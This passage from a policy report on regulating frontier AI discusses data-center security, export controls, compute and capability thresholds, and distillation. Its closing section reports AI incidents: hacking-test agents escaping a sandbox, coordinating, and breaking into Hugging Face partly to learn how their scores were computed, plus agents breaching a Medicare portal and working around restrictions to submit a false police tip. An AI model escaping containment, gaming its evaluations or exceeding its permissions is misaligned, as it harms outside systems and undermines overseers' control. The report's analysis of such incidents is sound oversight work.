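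Nevo, first author of the RAND report, has since proposed a national effort to reach the top level (*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*). Partial government funding for this effort would resemble the separate security funding that the National Research Council recommended for select agent laboratories.

### Which measures are binding

None of the security levels is legally binding. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to protect the physical infrastructure behind them, but that duty applies because of the model, not the building. In the United States, the binding rules that most affect data centers are export controls, which regulate chips as artifacts, although some of their conditions concern the places where the chips go.

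The American government came close to using chip exports to impose security requirements on data centers around the world. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo 2025) describes a rule from the last days of the Biden administration that sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies could import advanced chips freely, and adversaries effectively could not import them. Most countries could import only 50,000 a year unless the buyers met demanding security requirements. The rule would have capped computing power and set a security standard for foreign data centers, and the government would have enforced it by withholding chips. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025, shortly before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule.

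On November 16, 2026, Commerce issued new controls on advanced chips and on some activities at foreign data centers that give customers remote access to computing power, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The aim is to restrict China's remote access to advanced computing, as Kurland (2026) explains in *New Export Controls on Remote Access* for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank. Until then, a Chinese company that could not buy a chip could often rent time on one elsewhere. The controls took the form of an interim final rule, which has legal force, although the department can still change it after receiving comments.

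| Measure | Trigger | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Large clusters and large models | Revoked January 2025 |
| Customer identification, January 2024 | Foreign customers of US cloud companies | Proposed |
| Quarterly reports, September 2024 | Large clusters and large models | Proposed under the revoked order |
| Three-tier chip rule, January 2025 | Exporting advanced chips | Abandoned before companies had to comply |
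| Cloud Security Act, June 2026 | Suspected misuse of cloud services | Bill, with voluntary reporting |
| Remote access rule, November 2026 | Advanced chips and some foreign data centers | Binding |
| SL5 draft standard, March 2026 | Models a company chooses to protect | Voluntary |

The Cloud Security Act would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Its sponsors would have had little need for a voluntary channel if the 2024 mandatory reporting requirements had taken effect.

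Export controls also push operators to examine their customers, even without a formal identification rule, because a company can violate the controls by ignoring signs that a buyer will divert the technology. PYMNTS's *National Security Concerns Are Shaping AI Infrastructure Development* (2026), which summarizes advice from the law firm Morgan Lewis, warns that a customer's written assurance may not be enough when other facts look suspicious, and that companies may need to review how they allocate computing power. Scrutiny is uneven because each company decides how closely to examine its customers.

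### What operators would pay

Reporting is cheap for companies of this size. Commerce expected its quarterly reports to take 5,000 hours a year across all the companies covered. If 15 companies were covered, each would spend about 333 hours a year, or two months of one person's time. At the $157 an hour that Commerce used for lawyers in its customer identification proposal, the reports would cost all the companies together $785,000 a year.

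Customer identification would cost more because it covers more companies. Commerce put the annual cost between about $270,000 and $171.7 million, depending mostly on how many firms the rule would reach. The low estimate is for 25 cloud companies. The high estimate is for 1,837 companies because it includes every American telecommunications reseller, although Commerce thought most of them did not resell cloud services. The cost per firm ranges from about $11,000 to $93,000 a year.

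Both estimates may be too low for the largest companies. Commerce assumed that a cloud company would check between 100 and 1,000 new accounts a year, at about 20 minutes each, and the largest providers presumably open many more for foreign customers. CDC's official estimate of the paperwork for the select agent rules was far below what researchers reported. Even ten times the estimate would be a small sum for a company that owns 100,000 AI chips, but for a small reseller, $93,000 a year could be reason enough to stop serving foreign customers.

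Security is the main expense. SL5 requires special buildings, new kinds of chips, two people for sensitive tasks and a review of all software before it can access the weights. Many of these measures also slow research, which may bother developers more than the expense. Buildings and chips have to be planned years ahead, so a government that wants the option of requiring SL5 in 2029 has to settle many of the details soon. Laboratories have similar lead times, but BSL-3 rooms don't depend on chips that have yet to be designed.

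### Splitting the work

The simplest way to avoid a threshold that applies to each building is to split the computers between two buildings. Under the 2023 order, a company with a cluster of 6 × 10^19 FLOP/s in each of two cities would have exceeded the reporting threshold in total but would not have had to report either cluster. In September 2024, the Commerce Department tried to fix this by proposing to drop the single-site condition and count all machines connected at more than 300 gigabits per second.

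That helps with neighboring buildings, but a company could still use a slower link. Sending 810 gigabytes, the size of the largest Llama 3.1 model, takes about 22 seconds at 300 gigabits per second. Two sites that trained separately and exchanged a full set of updates once an hour would lose less than 1 percent of their time. Such infrequent exchanges can make the model learn less well, and developers would have to adapt their training methods. A company determined to avoid reporting could probably accept these drawbacks.

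Strict security would make it harder to split training across sites. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether anyone can secure long-distance links against the best state hackers. If not, split training might be impossible at SL5, or might require something like carrying drives between buildings every day. A duty to protect weights at SL5 would keep the most sensitive training in one place, where a cluster threshold works best.

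Developers can also improve a model without a larger initial training run, called pretraining, which teaches the model to predict text. After pretraining, companies train it further on particular skills and let it spend more computation on each answer, which people often call reasoning. Caputo argues that this weakens rules based on the amount of computation, including the order's cluster threshold. That seems only partly right, because the threshold depended on a building's computing capacity, however its owner used it, so a cluster devoted to reasoning would still have counted. A stronger objection is that this later work does not need a single huge cluster. Separate machines can each work on a different question, so a developer can spread the computation over many small sites.

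Some of the most valuable secrets are kept outside data centers, in source code, messages and people's heads. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers these secrets, the methods and know-how that make models better. An employee can pass on some of them in a short conversation. A competitor who learned such a method could train a better model on fewer chips, below the threshold. Physical security at the data center would not prevent that, though vetting and monitoring staff might.

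National rules have limited reach over data centers abroad. Boston's permit requirement did not apply in Cambridge, and an American duty to register clusters would not apply to a Chinese company's data center in China. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have covered American companies' foreign branches, and export controls reach further because they still apply to chips after they leave the country. Both depend on the United States making something that other countries need. As those countries make better chips, American conditions on foreign data centers will have less effect.

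### Models that run on small machines

Once a developer has published a model's weights, duties on large data centers hardly affect who uses it. Users often store each weight in half a byte instead of two, which loses some quality but shrinks the largest Llama 3.1 model to about 203 gigabytes. Four chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each can hold that. If each chip performs 10^15 FLOP/s, the four together run at 1/25,000 of the speed of a cluster at the order's threshold. Some newer open-weight models are larger, but they also need only a tiny fraction of such a cluster.

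Retraining a model with published weights to drop its safeguards also takes far less computation than the original training did. Security levels can't prevent this, because the weights are already public. *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and weights published by the research group FAR.AI, covers only closed models and calls open weights "a whole other situation". A facility rule could still give a government some warning before publication, since the developer probably needed a large cluster to train the model.

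### Learning from another company's model

Distillation lets a developer gain some of a stronger model's abilities without access to its weights. The developer asks the stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. AI companies routinely do this with their own models, for example to make smaller, cheaper versions. Leading American companies forbid customers to use distillation to copy their models.

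In September 2026, the US government accused six Chinese companies of distillation: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, they took billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from models including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The agencies call distillation the core of the companies' strategy and say it cut the time and money they needed.

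China's foreign ministry rejected the claims the next day. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who urged the United States not to make "unfounded accusations or smears" and attributed China's progress to technological self-reliance. This general denial does not address the details about particular models. Four of the companies did not immediately respond to questions.

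The accusation is probably broadly right. It is specific, and Anthropic and OpenAI had made similar claims earlier, although both have a commercial interest. But at least one passage needs correcting or explaining. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, and they list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the sources. Both of those models came out after that period, GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, and DeepSeek had already released R1 in January. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. Their claim that distillation was the core of the companies' work, and not just a help, is harder to check from outside.

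A threshold on clusters would not reveal any of this. Ten billion tokens come to about 40 gigabytes of text, which fits on a phone. They are less than a thousandth of the 15 trillion tokens that Caputo gives as the training data for a leading model. The questions look like ordinary customer traffic in the American data center, and the training on the answers can happen anywhere.

The agencies recommend that companies selling access to models watch for accounts that use far more than one subscriber plausibly could and subtly change the answers they give suspected distillers, and that developers, cloud companies and resellers share information. Sharing matters because the Chinese companies allegedly spread their requests over many providers, so that no provider saw the whole pattern. Some also used proxy services called "transfer stations", which hide where a request comes from. Identity checks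 at the cloud company would find only the proxy, so a duty to identify customers would have to extend to everyone who resells access.

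## What can thresholds on models do?

A government can put an AI model on a list by measuring how much computation went into training it, or by testing what it can do. Compute thresholds have legal force in the European Union and California, and New York and Illinois will follow on January 1, 2027. Capability thresholds appear mostly in companies' own policies, although the US government adopted a voluntary one for hacking ability in June 2026.

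Both are artifact triggers, like the pathogen list, but the duties fall on whoever trains the model rather than on everyone who holds it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York's law does not cover companies that only use, host or license somebody else's model. Keeping plague bacteria without registering is a federal crime, but someone who downloads the weights of a model above New York's threshold does not have to register.

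### Laws that count computation

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission, then test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the weights. These duties began on August 2, 2025, but developers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025).

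The European Commission could not enforce the AI Act's obligations for AI models until August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model itself, order changes, and have a model withdrawn. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026)). But the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026) calls "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice, and notes that most of the relevant companies have signed a code of practice.

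The three American states set their threshold at 10^26 FLOP, ten times higher. California's count, set out in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), includes the original training run and any later training that the developer applies to the model. Anyone who has trained or started training such a model is a "frontier developer" and must publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about serious incidents.

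"Large" frontier developers, whose revenue including affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous year, have heavier duties. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they look for catastrophic risks, reduce them and secure unreleased weights. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a real chance that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The model would have to help make a weapon of mass destruction, commit a serious crime without human oversight, or escape control. Large developers must also send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally, every three months unless they set another schedule.

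| | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10^25 FLOP, or a Commission decision | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than 10^26 FLOP |
| Revenue line for the heavier duties | None | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside check | Commission can test the model | None required | None required | Yearly independent audit |
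| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of turnover | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, framework and audit from January 2028 |

In all three states, developers must report an incident that threatens imminent death or serious injury to the authorities within 24 hours. New York's deadline for other incidents is shorter than California's, which Davis Polk (2026) counts among the main differences between the two laws. Illinois goes furthest. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the report, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* forbids the developer and the auditor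 from holding a financial interest in each other, a standard that no American biosafety committee has to meet.

New York and Illinois also come closest to the registration that the select agent rules require. To develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state, a large developer must file a statement of who it is and who owns it, and pay a share of the state's costs. Each state will publish a list of companies that have filed. But neither can reject a company for poor safeguards, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

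One detail in the state laws matters more than the headline numbers. The theft of a model's weights is a reportable "critical safety incident" only if someone dies or is injured as a result. A select agent laboratory, by contrast, must report a missing vial immediately, before anyone knows who took it. A developer that finds a copy of its best model on a foreign server would have no duty under this provision to tell the state, although a warning would be most useful then. Legislators could fix this by deleting the few words that require death or injury.

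Each company also writes the rules it has to follow. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, which turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty. But the company may change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A revision like the one in which Anthropic dropped its higher safety levels would therefore be lawful. The laws also give companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague, because a company that promises less is less likely to break its promises.

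*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, defends this approach, arguing that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) also describes California's law as a first step that mainly produces evidence for later policy. That is a fair description of the state laws, which do not let a state stop a dangerous model. Only the EU's rules give regulators that power.

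### Who is covered, and at what cost

The state laws probably cover about ten companies in full. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), a forecast written during a fellowship at GovAI, cites estimates that by April 2025 two public models had been trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and about 30 with more than 10^25. The numbers have grown since then, but one company often has several models. The Commerce Department's 2024 estimate of at most 15 companies for a similar threshold still looks reasonable.

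A few companies can still make up most of the market. Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois that Illinois lawmakers estimate the three states account for about 40 percent of the American AI market. A developer has little reason to write a separate framework for each state, so people elsewhere will get much of the benefit too. The laws may not survive, however. President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that he considers too burdensome, and Davis Wright Tremaine thinks New York's and California's could be prime targets.

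The size of the training run suggests what these companies can afford. If a chip that can perform 10^15 FLOP/s averages a third of that speed, training with 10^26 FLOP takes about 83 million chip-hours, which would cost about $170 million at $2 an hour. The EU's threshold corresponds to about $17 million, which a well-funded startup could afford.

Compliance costs little by comparison. If a large developer assigned 20 people to it at $300,000 each and spent another $2 million on audits and state fees, it would pay $8 million a year. That is 1.6 percent of revenue for a company just above the $500 million line and 0.016 percent for one with $50 billion in revenue. These inputs are guesses, but the total would have to be many times higher to matter to the largest developers. They would spend much of the money anyway, since California's legislature found that the major companies already publish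 such frameworks voluntarily.

The fines differ far more than the costs do. The EU's maximum fine for the company with $50 billion in revenue is $1.5 billion, while California's $1 million equals about ten minutes of the company's revenue. The state laws must therefore rely on publicity, employees who report violations, and companies' fear of lawsuits. Smaller frontier developers also have duties, but the civil penalties in California and Illinois apply only to large developers.

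### Why the number goes out of date

Regulators like to count computation because a developer can estimate it before training starts and an outsider can check it afterward. But computation is only a proxy for ability, which is only a proxy for danger. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, from the Institute for Law & AI, warns that definitions built on nested proxies tend to drift from their purpose.

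Thresholds on models can drift in either direction. As methods improve, developers get the same ability from less computation. If the amount needed fell by a factor of three each year, matching a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would take about 10^25 FLOP after two years and 3.7 × 10^24 after three, which is below even the EU's threshold. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that better training data has a similar effect.

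A fixed compute threshold also covers more ordinary models over time. The GovAI forecast is about 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 (plausible range 103 to 306), and about 81 above 10^26. Many of these will be well behind the best models at the time. A threshold can therefore burden the maker of a large harmless model and still miss a small dangerous one.

California's legislators had to choose which of these errors to guard against in an earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. One version covered any model that its developer could expect to perform as well as a 10^26 FLOP model from 2024, which would have included small models as they improved. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators replaced this test with a condition that training must also cost more than $100 million. The final version would have exempted more and more large models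 as computing got cheaper. The law that California later passed has neither provision, but it includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or behind the frontier, may become dangerous and require another law.

Thresholds can also miss progress made after the initial training run. The state laws count the later training that a developer does on its own model, so a company cannot avoid the threshold by moving work to a later stage. They do not count the computation that a finished model uses to think longer about each question, or the tools that customers connect to it. They also do not appear to count the computation another company used to train a model that the developer distilled, so a distilled model could come close to the abilities of a covered one with a much smaller total.

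The laws also differ in how they treat people who modify someone else's model. Under the EU's guidelines, a company that does so takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original (The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*). In California the developer is the person who used the computation, so a small team that strips the safeguards from a downloaded model is not covered. That may be unavoidable, because one person with a few rented chips can do this.

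Regulators can update a threshold, but slowly. The AI Act allows the Commission to change its threshold without a new law. An internal note from February 2026 listed a review of it among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later, experts and several EU governments were pressing for the update and tens of models were about to cross the threshold, but the Commission had still not committed to changing it (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). In California, the Department of Technology must recommend changes every year from 2027, but the legislature has to enact them. *Brucella* was also slow to come off the pathogen list, despite regular reviews.

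Any replacement for the compute threshold would have to be as practical. California's law directs the department to prefer definitions that developers can apply before training, that are simple, and that outsiders can verify (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025). A compute threshold does well on all three criteria, while a test of dangerous ability does badly on each because it needs a finished model, expert judgment and access to the company's systems.

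This is why many supporters of compute thresholds want them only as a first filter. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) calls them a "simple and clean, albeit imprecise" way to select models for closer attention, including tests of what they can do. Catching some harmless models is acceptable, since they would only have to go through a round of tests. The filter is much less useful against dangerous models small enough to fall below the threshold.

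### How companies test for dangerous abilities

A company must define a capability threshold before it can test whether its model has crossed it. Anthropic has one threshold for help with known types of chemical or biological weapons and a higher one for help with novel types. A company then chooses tasks that serve as proxies for the dangerous activity, runs the model on them, and decides whether the results indicate that the model has the capability.

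A model's hacking ability is easier to test than its ability to help make a biological weapon. Testers can set up a practice network with known weaknesses, give the model tools to attack it and see whether it gets in, and they can repeat the test hundreds of times. Nobody can let a model build a biological weapon to see whether it works. Testers instead use substitutes, such as difficult questions about laboratory technique, reviews by experts who try to extract dangerous advice, and trials in which people do harmless tasks with and without the model.

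A capability test can miss an ability because testers stop too early. If a model solves a dangerous task in 5 percent of its attempts, the chance that it fails ten independent attempts in a row is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent, so the testers would probably conclude that it cannot do the task. A user who made 100 attempts would have a more than 99 percent chance of succeeding at least once. This matters most in hacking, where an attacker can tell at once which attempt worked, whereas someone trying to make a bioweapon would not know which of 100 recipes to trust.

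The best evidence on biology comes from laboratory experiments with people. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI models from mid-2025. Both groups could use the internet. About 5 percent of those with AI and 7 percent of those without completed the core set of tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant.

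That result is only partly reassuring about those models, because so few people finished that the comparison came down to about four people against five. Even if AI had doubled the number who finished, to ten against five, a trial of this size would not have found a significant difference. When the team pooled the separate tasks, its best estimate was that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6, so AI could have been a slight hindrance or a considerable help.

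The trial also came out in February 2026, when the models it tested were already more than six months old. A careful experiment with people takes longer than the interval between new models, so its results will nearly always concern models the company has since replaced. A trial with novices is not designed to test whether a model has crossed Anthropic's higher threshold, because the people most able to make a novel weapon are experts.

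In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed that higher threshold, according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) by Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews new models. Mowshowitz agreed, but doubted that tests of this kind would catch a sudden jump in ability ahead of time. *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) records that Anthropic already treated that earlier model as having reached the lower threshold.

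His doubt seems justified. A test measures an existing model, and there is no reliable way to extrapolate from the results to the next one. Good enough tests between training and release can still catch a jump in capability before the public gets access. But they come too late to protect weights that were already worth stealing during training, or to limit what the company's own staff and agents do with the model before testing is finished. A company that expects to cross a threshold soon would need to pay for stronger safeguards based on a forecast, so that they are ready beforehand.

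The company that runs the tests has an interest in the result, as scientists do when they choose their own biosafety level. Illinois's auditors will check whether a developer followed its own framework, which is easier than checking whether the framework's tests were good.

### The government's own list

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an order that created something closer to an agent list. It told federal agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability within 60 days, and to decide what result would make a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency makes each designation after consulting other officials, according to *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

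The order is almost entirely voluntary. The developer of a covered model may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before a wider release, then release it first to "trusted partners" that the developer and the government choose together. The order expressly rules out using it to create a licensing requirement. The threshold that triggers it is also secret, understandably, because a published test of hacking ability would help attackers, and developers could train their models to do well or badly on it. But developers cannot plan around a threshold they are not allowed to see, and the American committee valued the pathogen list mainly for its clarity.

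Ten days later the government took a much harder line with Anthropic. The company had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, with safeguards intended to stop people from using it for hacking, and had withheld the related Mythos model from wide release. On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a license before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States.

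Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), based on a copy of the letter, reports that officials feared use by military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern. The government had told Anthropic that it knew a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the bypass had found only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones on short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

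Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the legal basis as new in two ways. The department had never treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It had also long held, in advisory opinions that were still on its website, that using software remotely is not an export. The firm thought the concern about foreign intelligence services had a factual basis, but knew of no precedent for a license requirement that covered all foreigners regardless of country. A customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside.

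More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to lift the restrictions. On June 26 Lutnick exempted Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that his letter cited significant progress in talks with the company. He later withdrew the June 12 controls. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) quotes his announcement that exports of the models no longer needed a license. At a hearing in July, the official in charge of export controls told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026).

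The episode is the closest AI has come to an emergency listing, and it shows how fast a government can act against a named model. The letter came three days after Fable 5's release. The government could act this quickly because one company ran the model on servers it controlled, so a single letter could affect every user. The same letter would have had no effect on a model whose weights were already public.

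A list needs clear public entries as well as speed. When CDC listed hybrids of the two SARS viruses overnight, it published the entry, so every laboratory could see whether it was affected. The letter to Anthropic gave other developers no criteria. When one of them released new models on June 26, it gave them first to a small group of partners at the government's request, which suggests that the voluntary system had become harder to refuse. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could instead publish a control based on the technical features that worry it. That would be a real artifact rule, because companies could check in advance whether it covered their models.

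The broadest proposal defines models by their traits. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with one of a list of "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a federal department for the subject. Congress has not passed it. The magazine Reason, which opposes most regulation, argued in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that existing systems would fall under the ban.

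Defining models by traits avoids the weakness of a compute threshold, since it covers a small model with a dangerous trait and not a large one without it. But the rule then depends entirely on how each trait is worded and tested. The US policy on dangerous biology experiments has the same difficulty with its seven outcomes, though its reviewers can weigh the benefits and let a borderline project go ahead. Under a ban, a loosely worded trait could outlaw a product used by a billion people, and a tightly worded one would be easy to design around. Casar has since given priority to a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. That ban would regulate an activity, so it wouldn't require classifying every model, but it would still need to distinguish such work from the coding help that engineers already get from AI.

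### Taking a model off the list

An AI developer that has deliberately made a model less dangerous might want an exclusion like the one biologists can get for a weakened strain.

A compute threshold alone does not let a developer get a model excluded by making it safer, because the computation has already been done. Removing material about viruses from the training data does not reduce it. The American state laws have no procedure for excluding a model. In the EU, a model above the 10^25 FLOP line is only presumed to pose systemic risk, and Article 52 of the AI Act lets its developer argue that it exceptionally does not. If the Commission has designated a model by its own decision, the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months. The same article requires the Commission to publish a list of the covered models, so a model could literally be delisted in Europe.

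The Chinese company Moonshot provided the best test so far of whether a model can be weakened. It removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 percent to 81 percent. Its predecessor had scored 33 percent.

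The filter therefore undid about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model. The model failed 19 percent of the tasks, twice the 9.5 percent it would have failed without the filter. That would slow some attackers down, but it falls far short of the loss of virulence that the select agent program expects. The most likely reason is that finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as writing and repairing programs, which developers want their models to be good at. Filtering may work better in biology, where more of the danger lies in specific knowledge that ordinary users never need.

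A score so close to a threshold is also tempting to manipulate. Moonshot's filter would have taken the model off the list if regulators had set the threshold at 85 percent, but not at 80 percent. Nobody knows how much real harm differs between those two scores. The select agent program avoids part of this problem by looking at what a strain does in animals when deciding whether to exclude it, and it can still refuse, as it did with the African swine fever vaccine candidate.

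Safeguards that the developer adds after training are a poorer basis for delisting. President Biden's 2023 order counted a model as dangerous even if its developer supplied it with safeguards, and it included models that someone could easily modify to gain a dangerous ability. The second provision suggests a reasonable test for exclusion. Before accepting that a model had been weakened, a regulator would give a separate team a fixed amount of computation and data to try to restore the missing ability. If a few days of extra training brought the hacking score back to 90 percent, the regulator would have little reason to exclude the model.

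If a model stays on its developer's servers, a regulator could run that test once and reverse the decision later if somebody found a better method. For an open-weight model, a mistake would be permanent. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, so anyone with enough chips can now try to put the missing material back into the model.

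## What do AI's own incidents show?

In 2026, AI companies disclosed enough accidents to start a record like the one biologists have of laboratory accidents. In most of the AI incidents, an agent did something on a real computer system that nobody had asked it to do. Two other cases began with people. Security researchers got into Anthropic's business systems, and an OpenAI engineer faces charges over a hidden recording device.

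### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from hacking. The models ran as agents in a sandbox that should have kept them off the internet. Some of the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. They reached parts of its live systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

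METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat. METR thinks they attacked mainly to learn how the test calculated its scores.

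The dates in OpenAI's technical report show who knew what.

| Date | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training reached the internet without permission | A team inside OpenAI |
| June 27 | An alarm went off about agents probing OpenAI's research network | On-call staff, who let the test continue |
| July 5 | Staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service | OpenAI's incident responders, who shut it down |
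| July 7 | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests | OpenAI |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which stopped the attack |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced the break-in, without knowing the source | The public |
| July 20 | OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents | OpenAI, which told Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI announced its part in the attack | The public |

On July 17 OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a worried customer, whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI had not yet connected the attack with its own tests. By the time it did, Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI knew about it, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

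The alarm on June 27 matters most for regulation because it came two weeks before the break-in. Monitoring detected the activity and staff traced it to the hacking test, but they decided the test could continue. The leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not understand that agents were communicating with one another. OpenAI accepts that it could have responded faster to some early signals. At Pirbright, similarly, several organizations knew about the old drains for years before the virus escaped.

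Unlike the government regulator that investigated at Pirbright, the outside investigators came at OpenAI's invitation and on its terms. METR's team, which included a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research, spent six days at the company. OpenAI limited the inquiry to June 26 through July 13 and could remove any nonpublic information from the report. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It acknowledges that it considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators when drafting the report, though it stands by its conclusions. The inquiry did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or its response. The report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but OpenAI is the only source for why the tests continued after June.

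A rule that hacking tests may run only on a network with no outside connection would probably have prevented this. OpenAI showed that such isolation was feasible when, after the attack, it cut off all outgoing connections from the research environment, at least at first. A duty to register large data centers would not have helped, because everyone knew where the machines were. The isolation rule would be the closest thing in AI to a biosafety level, but the "facility" is a test environment that a company can set up on any group of machines, so the duty would have to fall on the company running the test.

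### Agents on other people's websites

In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

By October 16 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). Journalists found at least one case before the company disclosed it. Reuters linked OpenAI to agents that had taken over a German website in May, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

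Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) described similar behavior by its Claude models, which had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal.

One of these actions was a false tip about an unsolved murder, which Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted to a Philadelphia police website in July. The tip ended up in spam, so it probably wasted little time. But Anthropic took two months to find and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026).

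These failures came mainly from the model's conduct, and containment can only partly prevent such failures. Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which should prevent a repeat during tests. It cannot do the same for the agents it sells, because customers want them to use the web.

The police tip also shows a gap in model thresholds. Claude Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's small, cheap models, so it may well fall below the state laws' threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Even a small model can submit a web form, and one that runs millions of times has many chances to submit a wrong one. A duty on the whole company would cover its small models too. Such a duty would probably not have prevented the tip, but a rule requiring the company to check its agents' actions on outside sites weekly could have cut the delay from two months to days.

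A quicker report would have been more useful in Australia. The Medicare portal's operators could not check what the agent had seen, or fix the weakness, until somebody told them. The weakness may have been open for about three months to anyone else who found it.

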